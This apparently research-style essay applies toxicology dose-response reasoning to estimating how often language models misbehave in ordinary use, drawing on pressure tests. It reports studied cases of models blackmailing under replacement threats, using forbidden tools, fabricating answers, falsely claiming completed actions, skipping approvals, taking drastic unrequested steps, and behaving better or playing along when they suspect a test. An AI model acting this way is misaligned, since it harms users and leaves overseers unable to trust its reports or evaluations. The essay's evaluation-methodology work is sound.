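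The additive-background argument depends largely on whether the chemical adds to the process that causes the background cases, and a high-dose curve can't show whether it does. Crump and colleagues conceded in 1976 that their argument fails if that process has a threshold and the background is still below it. They thought experiments could show fairly easily whether two causes of cancer work together, but showing that their effects add up in the way the equation assumes would be harder.

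A straight line drawn from a high dose can also underestimate the risk at lower doses if risk rises quickly at small doses and then levels off. A 1981 paper, *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, has this warning in its subtitle.

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order in which he called the linear model "flawed" and told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider specific limits instead. According to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, the commission kept the model because no alternative had enough scientific agreement to be used in regulation. The article also reports that large recent studies of nuclear workers suggest that low doses do raise cancer risk.

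In July 2026 the commission instead proposed to drop a different rule, which tells operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. According to McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, the limits would stay, and stricter precautions would apply as workers' doses approach them. So regulators can accept that risk falls in a straight line down to zero dose and still disagree about how much it is worth spending to reduce doses.

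### Background misbehavior in language models

Language models also misbehave without pressure, and what this implies for mild pressure depends on whether the pressure acts on the same process.

In an earlier example, a model deletes messages when threatened, but in ordinary sessions it deletes them only when it mistakes them for spam. The two causes are separate, so Abbott's formula applies, and a slight threat may barely raise the deletion rate above the rate from spam errors alone.

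A model might report unfinished work as finished in 0.1% of calm runs because it tends to produce whatever looks like a complete answer. A mild deadline may strengthen that tendency. If so, the additive argument would predict that each small increase in pressure slightly raises the rate of false reports, and everyday deadlines would matter even if none of them looked like a stress test.

Evaluators can test which case applies by combining two kinds of pressure. Suppose each kind alone produces misbehavior in 10% of runs, and calm runs have almost none. If the two work through separate causes, together they should produce it in 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of runs. If they add to the same process, the rate could be much higher. On all three curves in the earlier example, two doses of 5 add up to a dose of 10, which gives a rate of 50%. This only tests how the two kinds of pressure combine, so evaluators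 would still have to check whether either one shares a cause with the background errors.

Even if the response is linear at low doses, a straight line drawn from a high-pressure test may greatly overestimate the ordinary rate. If a model misbehaves in 20% of runs under pressure and 0.001% of ordinary ones, the factor p is about 20,000, and p/ln(1 + p) is about 2,000. The hit models describe cells, not language models, but they show that we may learn little from a straight line when the ordinary rate is tiny.

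### A dose has a zero and pressure doesn't

A dose of zero means that none of the chemical is present, and 10 milligrams is twice 5, but pressure on an AI model has no such zero. PropensityBench's zero-pressure condition includes a safe tool that keeps failing, and a test with a working tool may still include a deadline or an impatient user.

This matters because the curves above use the logarithm of the dose, which depends on where zero is. Suppose the doses in the example are levels of pressure, with misbehavior rates of 50% at level 10 and 10% at level 5, and an ordinary task is at level 1. The logit curve gives a misbehavior rate of 0.07% for the ordinary task. Another evaluator thinks even the ordinary task involves more pressure and adds 5 to every level. The measured rates are still 50% and 10%, but they are now at levels 15 and 10, and the ordinary task is at level 6. The logit curve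 now gives 0.69% for the ordinary task, about ten times as much.

Dropping the logarithm doesn't solve the problem. If the log odds rise in a straight line with the level, as in the earlier example with levels 0 to 4, moving the zero makes no difference. But the estimated rate at level 1 becomes 1.9% and depends entirely on the spacing between levels. A toxicologist could check such a curve against untreated animals, because it predicts tumors in 1.2% of them, but evaluators have no run that is free of pressure in the same sense.

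Safety factors don't transfer either, because a toxicologist can divide a dose by 100, but nobody knows what a hundredth of a threat of replacement would be. Evaluators can still borrow the benchmark dose if they describe the test conditions instead of assigning them numerical doses. For example, they could compare two models without extrapolating by reporting that one first exceeds a 10% misbehavior rate when the deadline is a day away, and the other only when its safe tool has also failed.

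### Why a bound is easier to defend

An evaluator who claims that the ordinary rate is 0.07% needs the right formula, the right zero point, the right spacing between pressure levels and a single cause of misbehavior across the whole range. Claiming that the rate is no higher than the 10% measured at level 5 requires only the assumption that, in the same scenario, less pressure never means more misbehavior. This bound uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't depend on the formula, the zero point or the spacing.

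A limit of 10% is too loose for most purposes, but evaluators can lower it by testing at milder levels. If a model completes 3,000 runs at level 2 without misbehaving, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% at that level, and the same assumption extends this limit to all milder levels.

A straight line can tighten the bound further, but only if the true curve doesn't rise above it. That assumption isn't safe for language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had used the forbidden tool in 37% of PropensityBench runs at level 0 and in 79% by level 12. A straight line between those points gives about 40% at level 1, but the actual rate was 58%. The rates are cumulative and the spacing of the levels is arbitrary, but an evaluator who had measured only levels 0 and 12 and used this line would have reported a limit that the model exceeded.

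Upper bounds on risk also tend to depend more on the test than on what is being tested. A National Academies analysis compared upper bounds on the risk of chemicals at low doses with the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the highest dose animals can take in a long study without serious harm other than tumors. The correlation between their logarithms was about −0.95, strong enough to predict a chemical's upper bound to within a factor of about eight from the tolerated dose alone, and the tumor counts added little. Similarly, after 3,000 runs without misbehavior, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% whether the model's true rate is one in 2,000 or zero.

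We therefore can't use an upper limit to rank two models that both passed, or to predict how many incidents to expect. It can support a decision when it is below the rate that can be tolerated. A company that could tolerate one false report in 500 tasks could act on a limit of 0.1%, while one that handles a million payments a day would need a limit thousands of times lower.

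## What if the response to pressure is not one smooth, rising curve?

An evaluator who uses a high-pressure rate as an upper limit assumes that less pressure never leads to more misbehavior. An evaluator who fits a curve also assumes that the rate changes gradually and has the same cause throughout. Each of these assumptions has failed in at least one experiment on language models.

### A single instruction can cause most of the change

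In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models 291 tasks that test whether they notice a problem, such as an unanswerable question, an ambiguous request or a mistake in a draft solution. Some runs opened with a threat to the model's survival, such as shutdown or replacement. Some ended with an instruction to ignore the problem, for example by answering every question and never refusing. In runs with both, accuracy fell by 12 to 30 percentage points in eight models. The threat alone changed accuracy by less than three points in every model.

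A self-published follow-up from 2026 looked for the point at which such instructions start to matter. It asked eight models about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country, at five levels of pressure. The right response is to decline to answer.

| Level | Instruction to the model | Correct refusals | Made-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| 2 | Try to answer even if unsure | 90.7% | 9.3% |
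| 3 | Answer directly and don't admit ignorance | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| 4 | Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| 5 | Answer or face shutdown | 51.5% | 48.5% |

The odds of a made-up answer rose about fivefold between levels 2 and 3, but by only about a tenth between levels 4 and 5. With about 640 answers per level, chance could explain the small changes at either end of the scale, but not the 26-point drop in the middle.

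If an evaluator had tested only levels 3, 4 and 5 and fitted a straight line on the log-odds scale, they would have predicted made-up answers in 31% of cases at level 2 and 25% at level 1, two to three times the measured rates. An evaluator who had tested only levels 1 and 2 would have seen no sign of the 35% rate at level 3.

Toxicologists' threshold models place such a jump at a certain dose, but here the jump may depend on what the instruction says. Level 3 is the first that forbids the model to admit ignorance, and the follow-up's author thinks this ban triggers the jump. The instruction also becomes firmer at Level 3, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) gives the author's reading some support from a different setting. Researchers planted instructions in a text that a model was processing, and the strictness of the wording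 did not predict whether models obeyed. The larger models followed even a mild "prefer" 97% to 98% of the time.

The follow-up is weak evidence for exact rates. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the eight models tested, ran the experiment. The two scoring methods, a text-matching program and an AI judge, agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The write-up gives scores for individual models only at levels 1 and 4, so we can't tell whether they all change at the same step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o hardly changed between those levels, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 98.3% correct refusals to 31.1%. Inventing a capital city is also much milder than sabotage, which may have no similar trigger.

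If the ban causes the jump, evaluators could learn more by counting how many companies include one in their system prompts than by ranking instructions from mild to severe. Kumar notes that similar instructions are common in customer-service bots and document-search tools, so some ordinary use may already be past the point where the jump occurs.

### More pressure can mean less misbehavior

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, built 16 scenarios in which following the rules would harm an AI agent's sponsor or get the agent shut down or reset. The agent had three permitted tools and three harmful ones. A run counted as misbehavior if it ended with the agent using the last of the harmful tools, such as one that submits falsified records.

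For their main experiment, the researchers chose high stakes, such as danger to life or very large losses, to bring out as much misbehavior as possible. When they varied the stakes for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, it misbehaved in 70.3% of high-stakes runs and in 88.2% of runs where the worst outcome was something like a small fine. An evaluator who used the high-stakes rate as an upper limit for milder conditions would have been wrong by about 18 percentage points.

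High stakes give a model more reason to finish the task, but also more reason to avoid causing harm. Which effect is stronger could depend on the scenario. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result in another experiment with the same model, where lower stakes reduced misbehavior from 79.7% to 68.4%. In that experiment the simulated environment blocked the harmful tools, whereas in the first it only issued warnings.

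They conclude that the environment's reaction determines the direction of the effect, but their figures cast some doubt on this. Both experiments include the same three high-stakes conditions. With blocking, the rate was 79.7% in one experiment and 64.1% in the other. With strong warnings, it was 90.8% and 70.3%, and with only mild warnings, 93.5% and 98.7%. The first two gaps are about as large as the effects of the stakes, so something else must have differed between the experiments. The researchers also set the stakes when they generated the scenarios, so the high-stakes and low-stakes runs may differ in other ways. The direction of the effect therefore remains uncertain even for this one model.

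Personal incentives give a clearer example. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) presented models and people with business dilemmas in which a company rule conflicted with a business goal. They could follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. One version added a personal benefit for breaking the rule, such as a bonus or a promotion.

With that incentive, people broke the rule in 20.1% of cases, up from 10.9%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6% to 4.0%. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which broke the rule in most cases without added pressure, broke it less often with the incentive. This opposite effect is clearest in those two models because GPT-5's rate was already below 4% and had little room to fall.

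Breaking a rule in GAIN isn't always misbehavior, since Kawarada and colleagues wanted dilemmas with no single right answer. But the result shows why evaluators can't rely on human intuition to rank pressures. A model can't spend a bonus that would tempt a person, and it may have learned to treat such an offer as a conflict of interest. In one case, GPT-4.1 acknowledged the incentive but followed the rule because a violation would put the organization at risk.

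A threat can reduce errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by 27 points when Kumar combined the instruction to ignore problems with a harmless opening message, but by only 16 points when a survival threat replaced the harmless message. Kumar suggests that the threat may make the model more cautious. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, but its difference of about four points could be due to chance.

### Pressures can change each other's effects

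The regression that Järviniemi and colleagues used assumes that conditions don't change each other's effects. Letting two conditions interact takes one more term:

ln(odds) = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a condition is present and 0 when it is absent, and c₁₂ is the additional effect of having both.

Fitting DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in Kumar's experiment requires this extra term. The model made errors in about 20% of tasks in the calm condition and 30% with the instruction alone, while the threat alone added at most three percentage points. With the threat and the instruction together, it made errors in 51% of tasks, compared with the at most about 33% expected if the two effects simply multiplied the odds.

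The threat multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.5 when the instruction was present, but had almost no effect when it was absent. If an evaluator used the factor of 2.5 to correct for the threat in a test without the instruction, an observed error rate of 20% would become an estimate of 9% for calm conditions, less than half the true rate.

In the five-level experiment, the effect of the shutdown threat also depended on the subject. Adding the threat at level 5 lowered the rate of correct refusals by 2.2 percentage points on geography questions, but by 25.7 points on medical, legal and technical questions, from 70.5% to 44.8%. The threat multiplied the odds of a made-up answer by 1.1 in geography and by 2.9 in the high-stakes subjects. The follow-up suggests that safety training may make models more careful in the high-stakes subjects and that the threat may cancel this extra care.

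That comparison is less certain than the geography results. It uses 360 answers, or about 45 per condition if they were evenly spread, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 6 to 45 points. The two scoring methods also agreed barely more often than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

Wang and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-235B to maximize overall welfare had opposite effects in two experiments. It raised misbehavior from 70.3% to 98.7% in the experiment with warnings, but lowered it from 79.7% to 56.8% in the one with blocking. The cause is uncertain here too, because there are unexplained differences between the two experiments.

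Checking for interactions takes a lot of data. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs, and for each pair an evaluator needs cases of misbehavior with both conditions present, with each one alone, and with neither. Misbehavior is rarest when neither is present, so the data are thinnest in the mild situations where the evaluator wants to predict it.

### The same act can have different causes

Engineers extrapolate from a stress test only if parts fail the same way in normal use. A model may misbehave because it is confused, playing a role, obeying an implied instruction, or pursuing a goal, and pressure can affect each of these causes differently.

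Sehwag and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the reasons that models gave for using the forbidden tool in PropensityBench. The most common reason was that the tool was necessary to finish the task. In many runs, the model cited the pressure itself, and GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B did so especially often. In others, the model argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, which was most common with the two Gemini 2.5 models. In a few, the model claimed to be serving a greater good. A model could give several of these reasons in one run.

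At level 0, a model can't cite a pressure message because none has arrived. But the safe tool is already failing, so the model can say that it needs the unsafe tool to finish the task. The mix of reasons must therefore change after level 0, and a single curve fitted to all the cases would combine misbehavior that depends on the messages with misbehavior that doesn't. Evaluators could fit the two separately, although a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

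Sehwag and colleagues report that more than 90% of the forbidden calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a pressure message. For Qwen 3 8B, this figure must exclude calls at level 0, where there is no pressure. The model used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of runs at level 0 and 75.2% under maximum pressure, so about three quarters of its misbehavior must have come before the first pressure message.

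Several results suggest that obedience plays a large part in misbehavior under pressure. In their high-pressure scenarios, Wang and colleagues used a system prompt that told the agent to put its sponsor's interests first, even if that meant bypassing restrictions. When they replaced this with a general request to create value for the sponsor, Qwen3-235B's misbehavior rate fell from 70.3% to 44.2%. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found that seven of 12 models followed users' instructions almost regardless of the payoff. Such a model could score badly in a pressure test that includes a harmful instruction and still behave well for a user who never gives one.

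Goal conflicts can have a similar explanation. In the UK AISI study, the system prompt gives the model its goal, so a model that pursues this goal against a user's wishes may be following one instruction over another. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the term "misaligned behaviour" because it implies that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often have other possible explanations. An especially harmless explanation in their chip-buying scenario is that the model was asking clarifying questions.

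Role-play may explain an odd result in the five-level experiment. Before some of the level 4 questions, the models answered three real questions on the same subject. In geography, this raised correct refusals from 53.7% to 72.2%. With questions about drugs, correct refusals were only 42.2%, compared with 70.5% for high-stakes questions that had no real questions before them. The author guesses that the real drug questions put the models in the role of a medical expert, who is expected to know the answer. These results need replication because they come from the part of the experiment with the poor agreement between scorers. If they hold up, a few routine questions can affect a model's behavior as much as a threat does.

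Evaluators can tell these causes apart by changing the scenario:

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce the misbehavior |
|---|---|
| Playing a role | Give the model a plain role and remove the drama |
| Obeying an implied instruction | Remove the instruction but keep the incentive |
| Confusion | State the task and the rules more clearly |
| Pursuing a goal | Make the misbehavior useless for reaching the goal |

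If removing an instruction stops most of the misbehavior, the high-pressure rate applies mainly to users and companies that give such instructions. If clearer rules stop it, the ordinary rate depends on how clearly people write their requests.

### A working safe option can remove the motive

PropensityBench's safe tool fails at every level, so the model always has a reason to try the forbidden one. When the safe tool works, the model can finish the task with it, and that reason disappears rather than just weakening. Extending a curve from level 12 down to level 0 therefore can't show how often the model would misbehave when the safe tool works.

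The ordinary rate then depends mostly on how often the safe tool fails. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of runs before any pressure message. If the safe tool failed throughout one task in 1,000 and worked in all the others, these failures would lead to about 47 forbidden calls per million tasks.

If failures are brief, the number of times a model retries the safe tool also matters. In the runs that ended in a forbidden call, o3 had first tried the safe tool 3.9 times on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.5 times. If each call failed independently 1% of the time, a model that switched to the forbidden tool after one failure would do so in one task in 100, while a model that switched after four in a row would do so in one task in 100 million. Real failures tend to come in clusters, so the actual difference would be smaller.

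Being able to stop or ask for help can also remove a model's motive to break rules. At 52% of pressure levels, GPT-4o said it was giving up, but the test sent it the next message anyway. In ordinary work, the task would often have ended there. When Kawarada and colleagues let models pass a decision to a superior, GPT-5 did so in 31% of cases without added pressure and in 54% to 72% with it. A test without this option could make the same model look much more willing to break rules.

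Some misbehavior could remain even when the safe tool works, because the forbidden tool needs no input and a model might choose it to save effort.

### Averages over many scenarios may still be smooth

Evaluators often want an average over many tasks, and an average can change smoothly even when individual tasks don't. Suppose the model never misbehaves in a given scenario below some threshold of pressure and always misbehaves above it. If the threshold differs between scenarios, the average misbehavior rate at pressure x is

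R(x) = (number of scenarios with a threshold of x or less)/(total number of scenarios)

The rate of misbehavior in each scenario jumps from 0% to 100% at its threshold, but R(x) rises gradually if the thresholds are well spread out. Toxicology's probit curve is based on the same idea.

Averaging doesn't smooth the curve when many scenarios share a threshold. The five-level results are averages over 90 questions and eight models, but correct refusals still fell by 26 points in one step, probably because every prompt at level 3 contained the same ban.

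An average can also hide reversals. Suppose a threat raises misbehavior from 10% to 20% in half the scenarios and lowers it from 20% to 10% in the other half. The average is 15% with or without the threat, so an evaluator looking only at the average would conclude that the threat had no effect.

When the average is smooth and the tested scenarios resemble real tasks, evaluators can use it to forecast the total number of cases across a large deployment, at least within the tested range of pressure. The forecast fails if the mix of tasks changes. Evaluators also can't use it to predict the rate at a single company, because an average of 1% could mean that the model misbehaves in 1% of runs on every task, or in every run on one task in 100. A company that uses the model only for that one task would see misbehavior every time. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by running each scenario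 many times.

A smooth average is least informative about very low rates. Suppose that under ordinary conditions the model misbehaves in one scenario in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios would have a 90% chance of including no scenario in which the model misbehaves under those conditions. The evaluator would then have to guess how the lowest thresholds are distributed, and so would again have to choose between the probit, logit and Weibull curves.

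## How do hand-picked scenarios and test recognition distort the curve?

Even if a model's true response curve rises smoothly, evaluators can measure a distorted one. They often revise a scenario until the model misbehaves, then measure the effect of pressure in that version. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and act differently as a result.

### Choosing the worst scenario

Suppose testers write 50 versions of a scenario that threatens a model with replacement, run each version 20 times, and keep the one with the most misbehavior. Suppose also that the model misbehaves in 5% of runs regardless of the wording or the threat. A typical version will produce about one case of misbehavior in 20 runs, but the worst of the 50 will produce 3.7 on average, a rate of 18%.

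The testers then run that version 1,000 more times without the threat and get a rate of about 5%. They conclude that the threat multiplied the odds of misbehavior by about 4.3, although the threat had no effect. The rate fell because of regression to the mean. The highest of many results is usually due partly to luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next test.

This error makes the curve too steep. If ordinary conditions lie one more equal step down, a straight line on the log-odds scale gives a rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 5%. So testers who look for the worst case at high pressure can underestimate the rate in ordinary use.

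Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still present would expose this mistake, because the rate would drop to 5% there too. But fresh runs can't correct for choosing a scenario where the threat happens to increase misbehavior. Suppose that in half the versions the model misbehaves in 10% of runs with the threat and 2% without it, and in the other half the figures are reversed. Testers who search only with the threat present will probably keep a version from the first half. More runs will confirm the 10% and the 2%, but across all the versions the threat has no average effect.

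Järviniemi and colleagues call this kind of mistake circular analysis. In their example, researchers start with a threat scenario that produces no misbehavior, revise it until some appears, and then remove the threat. The researchers should then expect less misbehavior even if the model has no tendency to protect itself.

### Tuning on random conditions

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid circular analysis when revising their own environments. They tested each revision on randomly drawn settings of their 12 factors and looked for changes that raised the average rate of misbehavior. In the example above, both kinds of version average 6% across the two conditions, so this type of search would not favor versions in which the threat increases misbehavior.

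They also picked the models for these trials at random. If they had tuned the environments on a single model, they might have found that model's particular weaknesses and made it look worse than the others.

Both steps protect comparisons, either between conditions or between models, but they don't correct the overall level of misbehavior, because the researchers still revised the environments to produce more of it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings, and suggest models may role-play more in environments built this way.

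Evaluators who measure a response curve can tune the scenario at randomly chosen pressure levels. The curve will probably still be too high, but its slope will be more trustworthy than if they tuned only at the highest level.

### What a contrived scenario can show

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, also at UK AISI, criticized research on scheming more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace ended much of the excitement about those attempts when he documented every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

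Summerfield and colleagues think that elaborate test scenarios may prompt misbehavior in a similar way. In the Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues, some models blackmailed an employee after learning from his emails that he was having an affair. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's supplementary material, the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. They accept that the result shows models can resort to blackmail, but consider it a poor guide to how often models would do so in real use.

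They also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Researchers might tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as another model does between finishing its task and shutting down, contradictory instructions may explain both results. This would matter for estimating ordinary misbehavior, because office workers often give contradictory instructions but rarely threaten to shut down their software.

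A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies accepted much of the criticism but defended the search for failures. If a developer claims that its model always follows the rules, one counterexample disproves the claim, even without a control group. He agreed that controls are essential for estimating how likely misbehavior is, since testers can easily instruct a model to show almost any tendency. He also objected that the Anthropic team had openly presented the blackmail study as a stress test.

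The two sides disagree more about role-play. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves offstage. The other side replied that users mostly meet one character, the helpful assistant, so that character's tendencies matter a great deal. When extrapolating to ordinary use, it therefore matters whether the model is still playing the assistant at high pressure. If the dramatic scenario has moved it into another role, the high-pressure rate describes a character that ordinary users seldom meet.

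### Detecting evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. *Why did my model do that?* distinguishes it from simulation awareness, where the model notices that its surroundings seem artificial but doesn't work out what the test measures. Simulation awareness is less of a problem because a model has to guess a test's purpose before it can aim for a particular result.

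Most evaluators look for awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This misses a lot. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI's results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
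| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought the newer model was less aware of tests. But asking afterwards can overstate awareness, because the question may give the model an idea it didn't have while it was working. Some studies have models sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that can do this doesn't necessarily recognize when it is being tested itself.

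Researchers also try to detect test awareness from a model's internal activity. To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from internal activity. None worked reliably, even though this model recognized tests by fairly obvious cues. Evaluators therefore can't yet tell with much confidence which runs a model recognized as tests.

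Real conversations can also lead a model to write that someone might be evaluating it. In the same study, the original Qwen3.5-27B did so in 9.5% of a sample of real user conversations, compared with 13.5% of a set of agentic misalignment scenarios. That sample came from a collection that may contain unusually many toxic requests, so 9.5% is probably too high for office work. Even so, zero is the wrong baseline, because test awareness biases an estimate of the ordinary rate only to the extent that it differs between the test and real use.

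### Does pressure make a test more obvious?

A model that reads about its own replacement and finds a convenient way to prevent it might well suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues checked for this in three Claude 4.5 models, which often mentioned being in a test. They ran the same kind of regression they had used for misbehavior, with stated test awareness as the outcome.

Goal conflict and threats each changed the odds that a model mentioned being tested by a factor of two or less. If a model mentions a test in 10% of runs without a threat, doubling the odds raises this to 18%. The researchers had expected conflicts and threats to matter more than the cues about human review and about whether the misbehavior would work, but the effects were similar in size. These results cover only what the models wrote, so pressure could have a larger effect on unstated awareness.

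Whether a model recognizes a test may depend more on other features of the test than on pressure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open-weight models' awareness of being tested in agentic misalignment scenarios depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. This awareness disappeared, even in capable models, after the researchers removed system prompt instructions that encouraged the model to think about its own thinking. If the finding about plausibility holds generally, an implausible task could reveal the test at every level of pressure. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the software environment.

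A small detail of a test can also affect behavior without changing the pressure. Many alignment tests have told models to write their reasoning inside "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" tags, and some researchers suspect that models have learned to act differently when they see those tags. Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this among the most capable models they tested, but the effect was small.

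### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

In their blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The odds of blackmail were about 18 times higher in the first group.

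This doesn't prove that suspicion prevented the blackmail. The model sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it more cautious in some of them could also have made it more likely to mention a test. The instruction to consider the question may have changed its behavior as well.

A newer study, *SayDo* (2026), found a smaller difference in the same direction. It gave hazardous tasks to language models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected an evaluation, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, because the most obviously dangerous ones could produce both more suspicion and more refusals.

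To check whether models behave better because they suspect a test, researchers change that suspicion directly. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with concepts such as fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognized them, although suppressing a feature could also affect the model in other ways.

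Other experiments of this type give mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. In a third, altering test awareness inside the models changed their behavior by different amounts and in different directions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it as separate.

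### Models that play along

A model that suspects a test may also do what it thinks the tester wants. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct. But it noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

Whether a model behaves better or plays along, its measured misbehavior rate at a given level of pressure is

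measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

where s is the share of runs in which it suspects a test. With the two rates for Claude Opus 4, an increase in s from 10% to 18% would lower the measured rate from 50% to 46%. An increase from 50% to 67% also doubles the odds of suspicion, but would lower the measured rate from 31% to 23%. The same effect of pressure on awareness therefore matters more when awareness is already common.

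The earlier example with pressure levels from 0 (ordinary) to 4 shows how this affects an extrapolation. Suppose the rates in that example apply when the model does not suspect a test, and that it suspects one in 50% of runs at level 4 and 20% at level 2.

| When the model suspects a test | Measured at level 2 | Measured at level 4 | Estimate for level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion has no effect | 1.1% | 20% | 0.05% |
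| It never misbehaves | 0.9% | 10% | 0.07% |
| It misbehaves twice as often | 1.3% | 30% | 0.04% |

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, both measured rates are too low, but the estimate for ordinary use is too high. Suspicion lowers the measured rate more at high pressure than at low pressure, so the line is flatter and gives a higher rate when extended to level 0. If the model instead plays along and misbehaves because it suspects a test, the line is steeper and the estimate is too low.

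These errors are small compared with the hundredfold range that came from not knowing the spacing between pressure levels. They grow if suspicion depends more strongly on pressure. If suspicion rose from 1% of runs at level 2 to 80% at level 4, the two estimates would be about 0.3% and 0.02%. The model that behaves well when suspicious would then misbehave in only 4% of runs at level 4, less than its true rate of 5% at level 3, so an evaluator could not safely use 4% as an upper limit for all milder conditions.

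Test awareness that is equally common at every level causes a different error. If the model suspected a test in half of all runs at both levels and never misbehaved in those runs, the slope would hardly change, but the estimated rate at level 0 would be only a little over half the true rate.

### What happens when tests become more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make automated tests harder to recognize. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone and everything the tested model deals with. At each turn, the auditor drafted four possible actions and revised each twice, using feedback from a copy of the tested model. The copy then chose the action that looked most like real use.

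The researchers measured realism by showing the tested model two transcripts at a time, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript about half the time.

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Score for concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
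| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The last column shows how concerning AI judges found each transcript, so it isn't a misbehavior rate. If models were simply hiding misbehavior whenever they recognized a test, the score should have risen for all four. GPT-5.5's score fell, which is hard to explain by test awareness because the model seldom mentioned tests to begin with.

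Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the revisions had changed the situations themselves. The realistic tests were longer and more gradual, put the model under less pressure, and usually gave it someone to contact. In the original tests, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior had consisted of drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing and was bluntly ordered to drop the matter. Without that combination of evidence and a blunt order, it raised its concerns through normal channels.

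The Claude models responded differently to the same kind of change. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the original tests, but it often went along with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't and skipped required approvals. Their original tests had given them fewer chances to behave this way.

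Making a test more realistic can also lower its pressure and change the kind of misbehavior it produces, so an evaluator who sees the score change can't attribute it solely to the model's awareness of being tested. A test full of obvious threats may overestimate how often a model takes drastic actions in ordinary use while underestimating how often it makes false reports.

Searching for the worst case can make tests less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues revised some tests for realism. In others, they used a similar amount of computing to let the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several branches of the conversation. When they kept the branch with the most concerning behavior, these tests scored higher for concerning behavior than the revised ones but were far less realistic on average. Evaluators who select scenarios for high misbehavior may therefore also select ones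 that models recognize as tests.

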